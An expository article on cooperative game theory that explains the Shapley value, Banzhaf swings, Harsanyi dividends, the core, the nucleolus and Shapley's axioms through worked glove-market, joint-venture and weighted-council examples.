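# The Shapley value, the Banzhaf index and related single-point values for cooperative games

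## Cooperative games and marginal contributions

Cooperative game theory starts from a list of what every group of players could secure by acting together. It leaves out the order in which individual players move and what each of them knows when moving, both of which non-cooperative theory models. One reason, given by Serrano (2007) in *Cooperative Games*, is that predictions that depend on the fine detail of an interaction can be very sensitive to that detail. Theorists use the list to try to work out what each player will get, what each ought to get, or how much each one matters. Economists use the method to split joint profits and shared costs, and political scientists use it to measure influence in councils and parliaments.

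The two best-known single-point values are the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in *A value for n-person games* (1953), and the Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965. A single-point value is a rule that assigns exactly one number to every player in every game. Shapley wanted such a rule because game theory assumes that players can evaluate any prospect they face, and having to play a game is itself a prospect. Without a way to value games, he argued, the theory can handle only fairly simple situations, in which games do not depend on other games.

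### Players, coalitions and worth

A game (with transferable utility) consists of a finite set N of n players and a function v. Any subset S of the players is a coalition, and N itself is the grand coalition. The function v gives each coalition a number v(S), its worth, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty coalition. There are 2^n coalitions, so a three-player game has eight worths and a ten-player game has 1,024.

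Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines the worth of a coalition S as what its members "can assuredly win", whatever the other players do. This definition rests on two assumptions. The first is that members measure their gains on the same scale, such as money, and can transfer them freely to one another, so a single total describes what the coalition has. The second is that outsiders would not badly hurt themselves by holding the coalition down to its guaranteed amount. If they would, that amount is too low an estimate of what the coalition can expect, and John Harsanyi devised a modified worth function for such cases. Shapley judged that many economic situations meet both conditions at least roughly, and the theory of single-point values mostly takes them for granted.

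The glove game is a small market in which player 1 owns a left glove and players 2 and 3 each own a right glove. A matched pair sells for 1, and an odd glove is worthless. Write 12 for the coalition of players 1 and 2, and similarly for other coalitions. Then v(12) = v(13) = 1, while v(23) = 0 because two right gloves do not make a pair. All three players together have only one pair, so v(123) = 1. Single players have worth 0. In the general form, there can be any number of left and right gloves, and a coalition's worth is the smaller of its left-glove and right-glove counts. Shapley studied markets of this type in *The Solutions of a Symmetric Market Game* (1958).

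Now suppose three firms are considering a joint venture, and firm 1 holds a patent that the others need. Firms 1 and 2 could earn 2 together, firms 1 and 3 could earn 1, and firms 2 and 3 could earn nothing. All three could earn 4, and no firm earns anything alone:

v(12) = 2, v(13) = 1, v(23) = 0, v(123) = 4.

Player 1 is indispensable in both games. A second right glove adds nothing once a pair exists, but a third firm raises the venture's earnings considerably.

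The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not yet include i puts a number on this. It is

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S),

the amount i adds by joining. In the joint venture, firm 3 adds 0 if it starts alone, 1 if it joins firm 1, 0 if it joins firm 2, and 2 if it joins both. In the glove game player 3 adds 1 on joining player 1, but 0 on joining players 1 and 2. A player thus has 2^(n−1) marginal contributions, one for each coalition of the others, and they need not agree. Two special cases are worth naming. A null player adds nothing to any coalition, and a dummy player adds exactly its own stand-alone worth to every coalition.

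### Games that coalitions win or lose

Votes fit the same framework as simple games, in which every coalition either wins and has worth 1 or loses and has worth 0. Shapley (1954), in *Simple Games*, described the losing coalitions as "completely impotent". Adding members never turns a win into a loss, and the usual definition also requires the grand coalition to win.

Most simple games that people meet in practice are weighted voting games. In a weighted voting game [q; w1, ..., wn], voter i casts wi votes as a block, and a coalition wins when its votes total at least the quota q. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) works through the example of a council of five members, A to E, with the rule [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]. There are 100 votes, so 51 is a simple majority. A and B win together with 55 votes. If A and C vote against B, D and E, each side has 50 votes and neither wins.

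A minimal winning coalition is a winning coalition that loses if any single member leaves. The council has five of them: AB, ACD, ACE, ADE and BCDE. ABC also wins, but it is not minimal, because it still wins if C leaves. The minimal winning coalitions describe a simple game completely, since a coalition wins exactly when it contains one of them.

No council member belongs to all five. A player who belongs to every winning coalition is a veto player, and the UN Security Council has five, its permanent members. A resolution there needs nine of the fifteen votes, with no permanent member voting against it. Leaving abstentions aside, Napel writes this as a weighted game with a quota of 39, in which each permanent member has seven votes and each of the ten others has one. Four permanent members and all ten others reach only 38, while five permanent members and four others reach exactly 39. Felsenthal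 and Machover (2004) point out in *Voting Power Measurement* that a permanent member's abstention has a different effect from either a "yes" or a "no", so no game with only two options per voter captures the Council's actual rule.

Some simple games cannot be represented by weights and a quota. Take six players in three pairs, AB, CD and EF, and let a coalition win if it contains at least one whole pair. Then AB and CDEF win, while ACE and BDF lose. If the game had weights and a quota q, the two winning coalitions would have at least 2q votes between them and the two losing coalitions fewer than 2q. But the two winning coalitions together contain each player exactly once, and so do the two losing ones, so their totals must be equal and the weights cannot exist. Napel gives this example and names some real cases without weights, among them the rule for amending the Canadian constitution and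 the US federal legislative system with its two chambers and president.

### Swings, and why votes are not influence

In a simple game a marginal contribution is either 0 or 1. It is 1 when the player turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining, and the literature calls that losing coalition a swing for the player. Each council member could join any of 16 coalitions of the other four. The swings among them are these:

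| Voter | Votes | Losing coalitions that win when the voter joins | Swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | B, BC, BD, BE, CD, CE, DE, BCD, BCE, BDE, CDE | 11 |
| B | 20 | A, AC, AD, AE, CDE | 5 |
| C | 15 | AD, AE, BDE | 3 |
| D | 15 | AC, AE, BCE | 3 |
| E | 15 | AC, AD, BCD | 3 |

Such a count can be checked quickly, because a voter's swings always equal the number of winning coalitions that include the voter minus the number that do not. The council has 13 winning coalitions, 12 with A and one without (BCDE), so A has 11 swings.

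A has 1.75 times as many votes as B but 2.2 times as many swings, so votes and influence are different quantities, at least if influence involves being able to change the result. The same rule can also be written with different votes. The councils [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] and [5; 3, 2, 1, 1, 1] have exactly the same winning coalitions, but measuring influence by share of votes would give A 35% in the first and 37.5% in the second.

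The gap can be much wider. Napel opens with a council in which three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and a simple majority decides. Any two of them win and nobody wins alone, so the member with 15% is in the same position as the member with 48%. Luxembourg was at the other extreme in the original six-member Council of the European Economic Community. It had one vote, West Germany had four, and a decision needed 12. A blog post titled *Voting power* points out that every other country had an even number of votes. The others could reach 10 or 12 but never 11, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome, which made it a null player.

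Felsenthal and Machover trace the complaint back to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787. Martin feared that each state's representatives would vote as a block and that the large states would have influence out of proportion to their numbers. He was right that influence can be disproportionate to votes, but Felsenthal and Machover report that it would have been almost exactly proportional to size for the thirteen blocks that worried him, when measured by Penrose and Banzhaf's method of counting swings. Weights can be a decent guide to influence in some bodies, but finding out which ones requires counting the swings.

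### Unanimity games and dividends

A list of worths counts the same gains repeatedly, and dividends remove this repetition. For example, if two players can earn 2 together, that 2 is also included in the worth of every larger coalition that contains them, unless something else offsets it.

The building blocks are unanimity games. For a fixed non-empty set T of players, the unanimity game u_T is worth 1 to every coalition that contains all of T and 0 to all others. The members of T are all veto players in it, and everyone else is a null player. Any game whatever is a sum of such games, each multiplied by a number:

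v = the sum over all non-empty T of d(T) × u_T.

The number d(T) is the Harsanyi dividend of T, and it may be negative. For a coalition S, u_T(S) is non-zero only when S contains T, so v(S) is the sum of the dividends of S and all its non-empty sub-coalitions.

Why does this always work, and in only one way? Start with single players. The only non-empty coalition inside {i} is {i} itself, so d(i) has to be v(i). Next take pairs. The worth v(ij) must equal d(i) + d(j) + d(ij), and the first two terms are already known, so d(ij) has to be v(ij) − v(i) − v(j). Triples come next, then coalitions of four, and so on up to N. Each coalition brings one new equation with one new unknown, so there is always a solution and never a choice. Casajus and Takeng (2024), in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value*, state the rule in this recursive form: the dividend of a coalition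 is its worth minus the dividends of all its smaller sub-coalitions. Unwinding the recursion gives a direct formula,

d(T) = the sum over all R inside T of (−1)^(|T|−|R|) × v(R),

where |T| is the number of players in T. With three players and nothing earned alone, it comes down to d(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23).

| Coalition | Glove game: worth | Glove game: dividend | Joint venture: worth | Joint venture: dividend |
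|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 123 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 1 |

The −1 in the glove game corrects for double counting. Player 1 can make a pair with player 2 or player 3, but not with both, because there is only one left glove. In the joint venture, the three firms together earn 4. The two productive pairs account for 3 of this, and the remaining 1 appears only when all three firms take part.

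A coalition can also have a high worth but a dividend of zero. Shan and Chu (2026), in *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks*, treat stretches of road as the players and toll revenue as the worth. In a small example, the pair {1, 2} has a dividend of 60 and the pair {2, 3} has a dividend of 30. All three players together are worth 90, but their dividend is zero because the dividends of the two pairs already add up to 90.

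The council's dividends are less intuitive. Each of the five minimal winning coalitions has dividend 1, ABCD, ABCE and ABDE have −1 each, ACDE has −2, the full council has 1, and all other coalitions have 0. The dividends sum to the full council's worth, which is 1 because it wins.

Marginal contributions are easy to calculate from dividends. When player i joins S, the coalition gains the dividends of exactly those groups that contain i and otherwise only members of S. When firm 3 joins firms 1 and 2, the coalition gains the dividends of 13 and 123, which are 1 each, so firm 3's marginal contribution is 2.

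### From 2^n worths to n numbers

A single-point value turns the 2^n worths of a game into one number per player. Paying each player what the others would lose if that player left can hand out more than there is to share. In the joint venture, firm 1 would get 4, firm 2 would get 3 and firm 3 would get 2, a total of 9, when only 4 is available. Paying each firm what it could earn alone would hand out nothing. Any workable rule has to set the weight given to each of a player's different marginal contributions, or use other features of the game, such as its minimal winning coalitions.

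Any such rule discards much of the information in a game. A game with n players has 2^n − 1 independent worths, so the five-member council is a list of 31 numbers and a fifteen-member body a list of 32,767. Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, shows how much of this information is kept by semivalues, the rules that average a player's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition joined. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index are both semivalues. Together, the results of all semivalues give n² − n + 1 independent numbers. For three players that is 7 out of 7, so the whole game can be recovered. For five players it is 21 out of 31, and for fifteen it is 211 out of 32,767.

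## Stable sets of divisions compared with single-point values

A single-point value gives each player one number, even when the worths of the coalitions leave that number open. The best-known alternative is the core, the set of divisions of v(N) that give every coalition at least its own worth. It may contain many divisions, one, or none. Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, credit the idea to Donald Gillies in 1953 and its use as a solution in its own right to Shapley in 1955.

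Write x(S) for the total that the members of S receive. A division is in the core when

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

If x(S) were below v(S), the members of S could earn v(S) on their own and each get more. The inequalities x(S) ≥ v(S) also imply that no core division gives player i more than i adds to the grand coalition, because the others would then receive less than they could earn without i.

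In the glove game, a second right glove adds nothing, so players 2 and 3 both get 0 in the core, which contains only the division (1, 0, 0).

The joint venture has a much larger core. Firms 1, 2 and 3 add 4, 3 and 2 to the value of the grand coalition, and none earns anything alone, so the core contains every division of 4 that pays firm 2 between 0 and 3, firm 3 between 0 and 2, and firm 1 whatever non-negative amount remains. This region is a pentagon with corners (4, 0, 0), (1, 3, 0), (0, 3, 1), (0, 2, 2) and (2, 0, 2). Firm 1, the patent holder, can receive any amount from 0 to 4.

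The council [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] has an empty core. In any core division, each winning coalition must receive the whole 1. A and B win together, so C, D and E must get 0. BCDE also wins, so A must get 0, and ACD wins, so B must get 0. All five payoffs would then be 0, but they must add up to 1.

### Veto players and balanced games

The council's core is empty because nobody on it has a veto. A simple game has a non-empty core exactly when it has at least one veto player. If player i has no veto, some winning coalition excludes i. In any core division, that coalition must receive the whole 1 and nobody may receive less than 0, so i gets 0. If nobody has a veto, everybody gets 0 and the payments cannot add up to 1. Conversely, if there are veto players, any split of the 1 among them is in the core, because every winning coalition contains all of them and so receives 1, while a losing coalition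 needs only 0.

The proof also shows that the core consists of every possible split among the veto players. In the UN Security Council, if abstentions are ignored, the core divisions give everything to the five permanent members, in any proportions, and nothing to the ten elected members. An elected member can still turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so the core is a poor guide to influence there.

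For games in general, Olga Bondareva and Shapley independently found the condition for a non-empty core in the 1960s. Give every coalition S other than N a weight γ(S) ≥ 0, such that for each player the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. In the form that Abe and Nakada (2018) use in *Generalized Potentials, Value, and Core*, the theorem is that the core is non-empty if and only if

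the sum over S of γ(S) × v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every such choice of weights. A game that passes is balanced. One way to read the weights is as a timetable: each player has one day to divide among coalitions, and S operates for a fraction γ(S) of the day. If some timetable earns more than v(N), then no division of v(N) can satisfy all the coalitions in it. This half of the theorem is easy. For a core division, the weighted worths are at most the weighted payments to the same coalitions, and those payments add up to v(N), because each player counts with a total weight of 1. The other half follows from the duality theorem of linear programming.

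The council fails the test. In a list of eight winning coalitions, with AB included twice, ACD, ACE and ADE once each, and BCDE three times, each council member appears exactly five times. Any division of 1 therefore gives the eight coalitions a total of 5, but they need 8.

With three players the theorem comes down to five inequalities, as Dehez and Pacini show. Only one of them matters if the game is superadditive, meaning that separate coalitions never lose by joining forces:

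v(12) + v(13) + v(23) ≤ 2 × v(123).

The joint venture meets the condition easily, with 3 on the left side and 8 on the right. The glove game meets it with equality, at 2 on each side, which is why its core is a single point. In a three-member council where any two members win, the left side is 3 and the right side is 2, so the core is empty.

### Agreements that last and positions that have a price

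People compute the core to find which agreements no group would overturn, but they usually compute a value for a different purpose. Aumann and Shapley (1970), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV*, describe a player's value as "an a priori opinion of what it is worth to him" to play the game. Others treat it as a fair share. Neither reading implies that players left to bargain would settle on those numbers.

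The two answers can differ greatly. The Shapley value pays each player the average of their marginal contributions over all orders of arrival. In the glove game, it is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Players 1 and 2 together get 5/6 but could earn 1 on their own, so the Shapley value is outside the core.

The core is hard to accept as a description of how much each owner matters. Players 2 and 3 could jointly stop player 1 from selling anything, but the core inequality for the pair 23 includes only the 0 that they could earn by themselves. If the two made a binding agreement to bargain as one, they would face player 1 on equal terms, and any split would be stable.

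A small change in the game can also change the core completely. In a market with 1,000 owners of left gloves and 1,001 owners of right gloves, the others can still make 1,000 pairs without any one right-glove owner, so in the core every right-glove owner gets 0 and every left-glove owner gets 1. If two right-glove owners leave, the remaining right-glove owners get all the income instead. In the original market, the Shapley value gives each left-glove owner about 0.51 and each right-glove owner about 0.49, which seems a far better summary of a market that is almost in balance.

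The core is also often uninformative. It is empty for the council, even though it still makes sense to ask how much A's 35 votes matter, and it contains almost every possible division for the joint venture.

The main objection to values is that the divisions they give can be unstable. If three firms agree by contract to divide their earnings by the Shapley value, and two of them could earn more together without the third, those two have a reason to leave. This is a serious problem for anyone using a value to divide money among people who are free to leave. It matters much less when the value is used to price a position in the game or measure voting influence, because nobody is then proposing it as a division.

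### When the Shapley value is stable

The conflict does not arise in convex games, a large class in which a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows. Shapley proved in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965) that a convex game always has a core and that the value is the centre of gravity of the core's corner points. He published the result in a journal in 1971.

The Shapley value of a convex game is in the core. To see why, suppose the players arrive one at a time and each receives the amount they add on arrival. Each member of a coalition S joins a group that includes all the earlier members of S and perhaps some outsiders. Because the game is convex, the outsiders cannot lower that member's contribution. The members of S together therefore receive at least v(S), which is what they would have received by arriving without any outsiders. So the payments are in the core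 for every order of arrival. The Shapley value is the average of these payments over all orders, and an average of core divisions is also in the core.

The joint venture is convex. Its six orders give these payments:

| Order of arrival | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
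| 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 11/6 | 4/3 | 5/6 |

The rows are the five corners of the core, with (4, 0, 0) appearing twice. Averaging the five corners without the repetition would give (7/5, 8/5, 1), which is not the Shapley value. Dietzenbacher and Sudhölter (2020) state in *Hart-Mas-Colell consistency and the core in convex games* that the core of any convex game consists of all weighted averages of these payment lists, and that the Shapley value is the average that weights every order equally.

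The Shapley value can also be in the core when the game is not convex. Abe and Nakada give an exact condition in terms of dividends. The Shapley value splits each coalition's dividend equally among its members, so a group T receives all the dividends of coalitions inside T, which add up to v(T), plus a share of the dividends of coalitions that mix its members with outsiders. The Shapley value is in the core if and only if these mixed shares add up to at least 0 for every T. In the glove game, players 1 and 2 receive half of the dividend of 13, which is +1/2, and two-thirds of the dividend of 123, which is −2/3. These shares add up to −1/6, so the two players together receive 1/6 less than v(12).

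A game can have a non-empty core and still be far from convex, as an example by Dehez and Pacini shows. Players 1, 2 and 3 earn 25, 15 and 20 alone, while the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} earn 40, 69 and 66. As the worth of the grand coalition rises, the core becomes non-empty at 91, the Shapley value enters the core at 97, and the game becomes convex only at 115. Between 91 and 97, stable divisions exist, but the Shapley value pays players 2 and 3 together less than the 66 they could earn as a pair.

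Dehez and Pacini also calculated how common each case is among superadditive three-player games with a non-empty core. They rescaled the games so that single players earn 0 and the grand coalition earns 1, and treated all possible worths of the pairs as equally likely. The Shapley value is in the core in 64% of these games, and 30% are convex. Real games do not come from a uniform distribution, so these percentages are a poor guide to practice, but they show that the glove game is not an isolated exception.

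### Large markets

The core and the Shapley value also come together in some very large markets. Aumann and Shapley studied non-atomic games, which have infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. They proved that the core has exactly one member, and that this member is the value, if the game meets three further conditions:

- It is superadditive.
- It has constant returns to scale, so a group containing half of every type of player earns half as much as the whole market.
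- It is smooth, which roughly means that worth has no kinks as the composition of a coalition changes.

The main example is an economy of small producers who each own some raw material. A coalition pools its material and gives it to the members who can use it best, and its worth is its total output.

The value gives each player their average contribution when the players arrive in random order. In a huge market, the players already present when someone arrives almost always have about the same mix as the whole market, and under constant returns a newcomer adds the same amount to such a group as to the full market. The value therefore gives each player what they add to the grand coalition, which is also the most they can receive in the core. With smoothness and constant returns, these contributions add up to exactly v(N), so no one can receive less in the core, and the value and the core agree.

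Large glove markets illustrate the theorem and its limits. With 1,000 left gloves and 2,000 right gloves, the Shapley value gives each left-glove owner about 0.998, close to the 1 given by the core. Almost every random group of owners has more right gloves than left, so an extra left glove nearly always makes a new pair. When the numbers are equal, a random group is as likely to be short of left gloves as of right gloves, and the function that gives the number of pairs has a kink at that point. The Shapley value is then 1/2 for everyone, while the core contains every price for a left glove from 0 to 1.

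Here the value is the midpoint of the core. *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (Neyman, 2001) reports a theorem by Sergiu Hart that explains why. If the Shapley values of finite approximations to the infinite market approach the same limit however the market is divided, that limit must be the core's centre of symmetry. Some cores have no such centre. For example, if a product needs three matching parts in equal supply, the core is a triangle of possible prices, and the limit depends on how the market is divided into finitely many players. Hart and Jean-François Mertens each constructed values for markets of this kind that average the core's extreme points.

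The theorem also does not cover markets with a monopolist or a few big firms, because those firms are not negligible. It does not cover voting either, because half of an electorate cannot obtain half of what the whole electorate can. According to Neyman, when there are many small voters and the quota is not close to 0 or to the total, the Shapley value of any bloc is close to its share of the votes. The core of such a game is empty, because no voter has a veto.

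### The nucleolus

Schmeidler (1969), in *The nucleolus of a characteristic function game*, used the idea behind the core to select a single division. The complaint of a coalition S is v(S) − x(S), its worth minus what its members receive. It is positive if S could do better by leaving and negative if S gets more than its worth. Among the divisions that pay each player at least their stand-alone worth, the method keeps those whose largest complaint is as small as possible. If several remain, it minimizes the second-largest complaint among them, and so on. This process leaves exactly one division, the nucleolus.

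In a core division no complaint is above 0. The nucleolus makes the largest complaint as small as possible, so it is in the core whenever the core is nonempty. In the glove game it is (1, 0, 0), the same extreme division as the core. In the joint venture it is (3/2, 3/2, 1), so firms 1 and 2 get the same amount even though firm 2 can earn nothing without firm 1's patent. The Shapley value gives firm 1 half a unit more than firm 2.

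Unlike the core, the nucleolus gives an answer when no division is stable. *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) gives an example in which the pairs 12, 13 and 23 earn 20, 30 and 40 and all three players together earn 42. An equal split gives each player 14 and leaves the pair 23 with a complaint of 12. The pairs can earn 90 in total, but any division gives them 84 in total, so their complaints always add up to 6. The largest complaint is therefore at least 2, and the division (4, 14, 24) gives every pair a complaint of exactly 2. The same reasoning gives (3/8, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8) for the council, in proportion to the weights in its shorter form [5; 3, 2, 1, 1, 1]. Researchers have also tried using the nucleolus to predict how councils divide budgets.

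The nucleolus also has an unexpected claim to fairness. The Talmud discusses creditors owed 100, 200 and 300 by an estate too small to pay them all. If the estate is 100, they share it equally, and if it is 300, each receives half of their claim. If it is 200, they receive 50, 75 and 75, which looked so odd that some scholars blamed a copying error. Iñarra and colleagues recount how Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler explained the divisions in 1985. They defined a game in which a coalition of creditors is worth whatever remains of the estate after everyone else has been paid in full, and showed that the nucleolus gives all three divisions.

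### When a bigger total means a smaller payment

In 1974 Nimrod Megiddo found a nine-player game in which raising only the worth of the grand coalition lowers one player's payoff under the nucleolus. Hokari's *The nucleolus is not aggregate-monotonic on the domain of convex games* (2000) showed that this can happen even in a convex game with only four players.

A player's payoff under the nucleolus can fall when the grand coalition's worth rises. Let the coalitions 12, 123, 124 and 134 each be worth 6, the grand coalition 12, and every other coalition 0. The nucleolus is (5, 3, 2, 2). If the grand coalition's worth rises to 15, the nucleolus becomes (4.5, 4.5, 3, 3), so player 1 loses half a unit, although no coalition can earn anything without player 1. The least satisfied coalitions are 3 alone, 4 alone and the pair 12, and they share the extra 3 equally. Coalition 134 therefore gains 2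 through players 3 and 4. To keep player 2 level with that coalition, the nucleolus gives player 2 the pair's whole gain of 1 plus half a unit from player 1. The Shapley value would give each player an extra 3/4.

Tauman and Zapechelnyuk, in *On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions*, argue that this need not be a defect, and give a four-player game from a class of economic settings where they find the monotonicity requirement unappealing. Their argument has some merit, because the smaller coalitions matter less as the total grows, and player 1's advantage comes entirely from belonging to all the productive ones. That would explain why player 1's share of the total falls, but a fall in the amount itself is harder to defend, particularly if player 1 could have prevented the total from growing.

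The defect is also avoidable. Arin (2010) points out in *Monotonic core solutions* that the per capita nucleolus, which divides each coalition's complaint by its number of members before comparing complaints, never lowers anyone's payment when only the total rises. It too picks a division in the core whenever the core is nonempty. *Aggregate monotonic stable single‐valued solutions for cooperative games* (2012) shows that a rule can have both properties while also treating identical players equally and paying dummy players exactly their own worth.

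The Shapley value averages marginal contributions, so if the worth of one coalition rises while all the others stay the same, no member of that coalition loses. Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, proved that no rule that always picks from the core when it is non-empty can guarantee this with five or more players. Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, extended this result to four players and found infinitely many such rules that do guarantee it with three.

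Arin's games provide a short proof that, with four players, no monotonic rule can always choose a core division. Players 1 and 2 each own a left glove, players 3 and 4 each own a right glove, and each pair sells for 12, so the total is 24. Suppose the worth of coalition 234 rises to 24. The only core division is then (0, 0, 12, 12). A monotonic rule cannot lower player 2's payoff when a coalition containing player 2 improves, so it must have given player 2 at most 0 in the original game. Raising the worth of 134 instead gives the same result for player 1, and raising 124 or 123 gives it for players 4 and 3. The rule must therefore have given every player at most 0, which is impossible because the payoffs add up to 24.

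Izquierdo and Rafels, in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, proved that the same conflict arises for any rule that selects one or more core divisions, including the rule that returns the whole core. They quote Maschler's view that anyone who considers monotonicity essential, for instance because it gives people an incentive to improve what they can do, must sometimes discard the core and should not recommend the nucleolus.

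## The Shapley value and its original axioms

The Shapley value escapes this conflict because it does not aim at a stable division. Three equivalent formulas define it.

### Three formulas for one number

The first formula averages player i's marginal contributions over all n! orders in which the players can arrive:

φ_i(v) = (1/n!) × the sum over all orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where P is the set of players who arrive before i. The six orders of the glove game give these payments:

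| Order of arrival | Player 1 (left glove) | Player 2 (right glove) | Player 3 (right glove) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Player 1 completes a pair in every order except the two where player 1 comes first. A right-glove owner adds value only when arriving second, directly after player 1.

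Many orders repeat the same calculation, because a player's contribution depends on who has already arrived and not on the order in which they came. If the earlier arrivals form a coalition S with s members, they could have come in s! sequences, and the n − s − 1 players after i can come in (n − s − 1)! sequences. Grouping the orders in this way gives the second formula:

φ_i(v) = the sum over all S without i of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

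With three players, the weights are 1/3 for arriving first, 1/6 for joining each single player, and 1/3 for arriving last. For any n, the weights of all coalitions of one size add up to 1/n. The formula is therefore equivalent to drawing a size from 0 to n − 1 with equal probability and then drawing a coalition of that size at random. Shapley described the result in 1967 as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

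Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, rearranges the formula, keeping the same weights but replacing the marginal contribution with v(N \ S) − v(S). The value therefore depends only on the differences between what each coalition earns and what everyone outside it earns. This is why it reflects the right-glove owners' joint power to block a sale, while the core does not.

The third formula splits each coalition's dividend equally among its members:

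φ_i(v) = the sum over all T containing i of d(T)/|T|.

To see that it agrees with the other two, consider the unanimity game u_T. A player adds 1 only when they are the last member of T to arrive. Each member of T is last in the same number of orders, so each member's average contribution is 1/|T|. Every game is a sum of unanimity games weighted by their dividends, and average marginal contributions are linear in the game, so the agreement extends to all games.

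Splitting each coalition's dividend equally among its members gives the joint venture's Shapley value without the need to list the orders in which the firms could join. With dividends of 2 for coalition 12 and 1 each for 13 and 123, firm 1 gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6, firm 2 gets 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, and firm 3 gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

### Four axioms, originally three

Averaging over orders is only one of many ways to combine marginal contributions. Shapley's reason for choosing it was that no other rule has a certain short list of properties. *Advances in Value Theory* gives the list in its usual modern form:

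- **Efficiency:** the payoffs add up to v(N).
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same payoff.
- **Null player property:** a null player gets 0.
- **Additivity:** if v + w is the game in which each coalition S is worth v(S) + w(S), each player's payoff in v + w is the sum of that player's payoffs in v and w.

Shapley's 1953 paper has three axioms, which Sobolev restates in the encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*. Two are additivity and a version of symmetry in which renaming the players only renames their payoffs. The third requires the members of every carrier T to receive v(T) between them. A coalition T is a carrier if v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every coalition S, which means that players outside T don't affect the worth of any coalition.

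This condition implies efficiency and the null player property. The grand coalition is always a carrier, so the payoffs must add up to v(N). If player i is a null player, the other players also form a carrier and must receive v(N) in total, which leaves 0 for i. Conversely, everyone outside a carrier is a null player, so the two modern axioms imply the original one.

### Why only one rule satisfies them

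The proof starts with unanimity games multiplied by some number c, for which three of the axioms alone determine the value. In such a game, every coalition containing a fixed coalition T is worth c, and all others are worth 0.

1. Players outside T are null players and get 0.
2. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all get the same.
3. By efficiency the payoffs add up to c, so each member of T gets c/|T|.

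Any game v is the sum of the games d(T) × u_T, one for each coalition T, and the three steps determine every player's payoff in each of these games. By additivity, player i's payoff in v must be the sum of d(T)/|T| over all T containing i, which is the third formula above.

So at most one rule can satisfy the axioms, and the Shapley value does. In any order of arrival, the marginal contributions add up to v(N), because each is the increase in worth when a player joins. Their average is therefore efficient. Null players add 0 in every order, so their average is 0. Averaging over all orders ignores the players' names. A player's marginal contribution in v + w is the sum of its marginal contributions in v and w, so the average is additive.

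Shapley proved the theorem for superadditive games. That makes negative dividends awkward, because a unanimity game multiplied by a negative number is not superadditive. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation solves the problem. In the glove game,

v + u_123 = u_12 + u_13,

and all four games are superadditive. The right side gives player 1 a payoff of 1/2 + 1/2, and u_123 gives player 1 a payoff of 1/3, so v must give player 1 the remaining 2/3. Dubey (1975), in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, gave a simpler proof for all games.

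The theorem is only as persuasive as its axioms, and critics have disputed all four.

### Is a sum of games just two games?

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made the best-known objection to the additivity axiom in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957). They argued that the sum of two games is a new game with its own structure, and that there is no general reason to expect people to play it as if the two parts were separate.

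The joint venture is the sum of 2 × u_12, u_13 and u_123, which can be thought of as three contracts. If the firms negotiate each contract separately and split it equally among those whose consent it needs, the result is the Shapley value. But firm 2 might refuse to sign one contract until it gets better terms on another. The nucleolus satisfies the other three axioms and splits each contract equally among the firms it needs, yet it gives the firms (3/2, 3/2, 1) in the combined venture.

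Narahari's version of the axiom suggests one reply. Suppose a coin toss before a cricket match determines whether the team plays game v or game w. If v has probability p, the axiom requires a player's payoff in the averaged game pv + (1 − p)w to equal p times the payoff in v plus 1 − p times the payoff in w. A player's prospects before the toss should be the average of their prospects after it. Together with the other axioms, this condition implies additivity, although it sounds much milder. Every player gets 0 in the zero game, so averaging a game with the zero game shows that halving all the worths must halve all the payoffs. The payoff in v + w is therefore twice the payoff in the equally weighted average of v and w, and so equals the sum of the payoffs in v and w.

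The reply works if the players bargain after the toss. If they can sign agreements beforehand, they are bargaining over the averaged worths, and Luce and Raiffa's doubt applies to that game too.

Uniqueness also does not require additivity for every pair of games. *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) shows that the axioms determine a game's value even if they are applied only to that game, its subgames, and the games formed by adding and subtracting these. In a subgame, only the players in a given subset contribute to a coalition's worth. For the joint venture, subtracting the subgames of the pairs 12 and 13 leaves u_123, so the proof does not need to add the joint venture to an unrelated game, such as a parliamentary vote.

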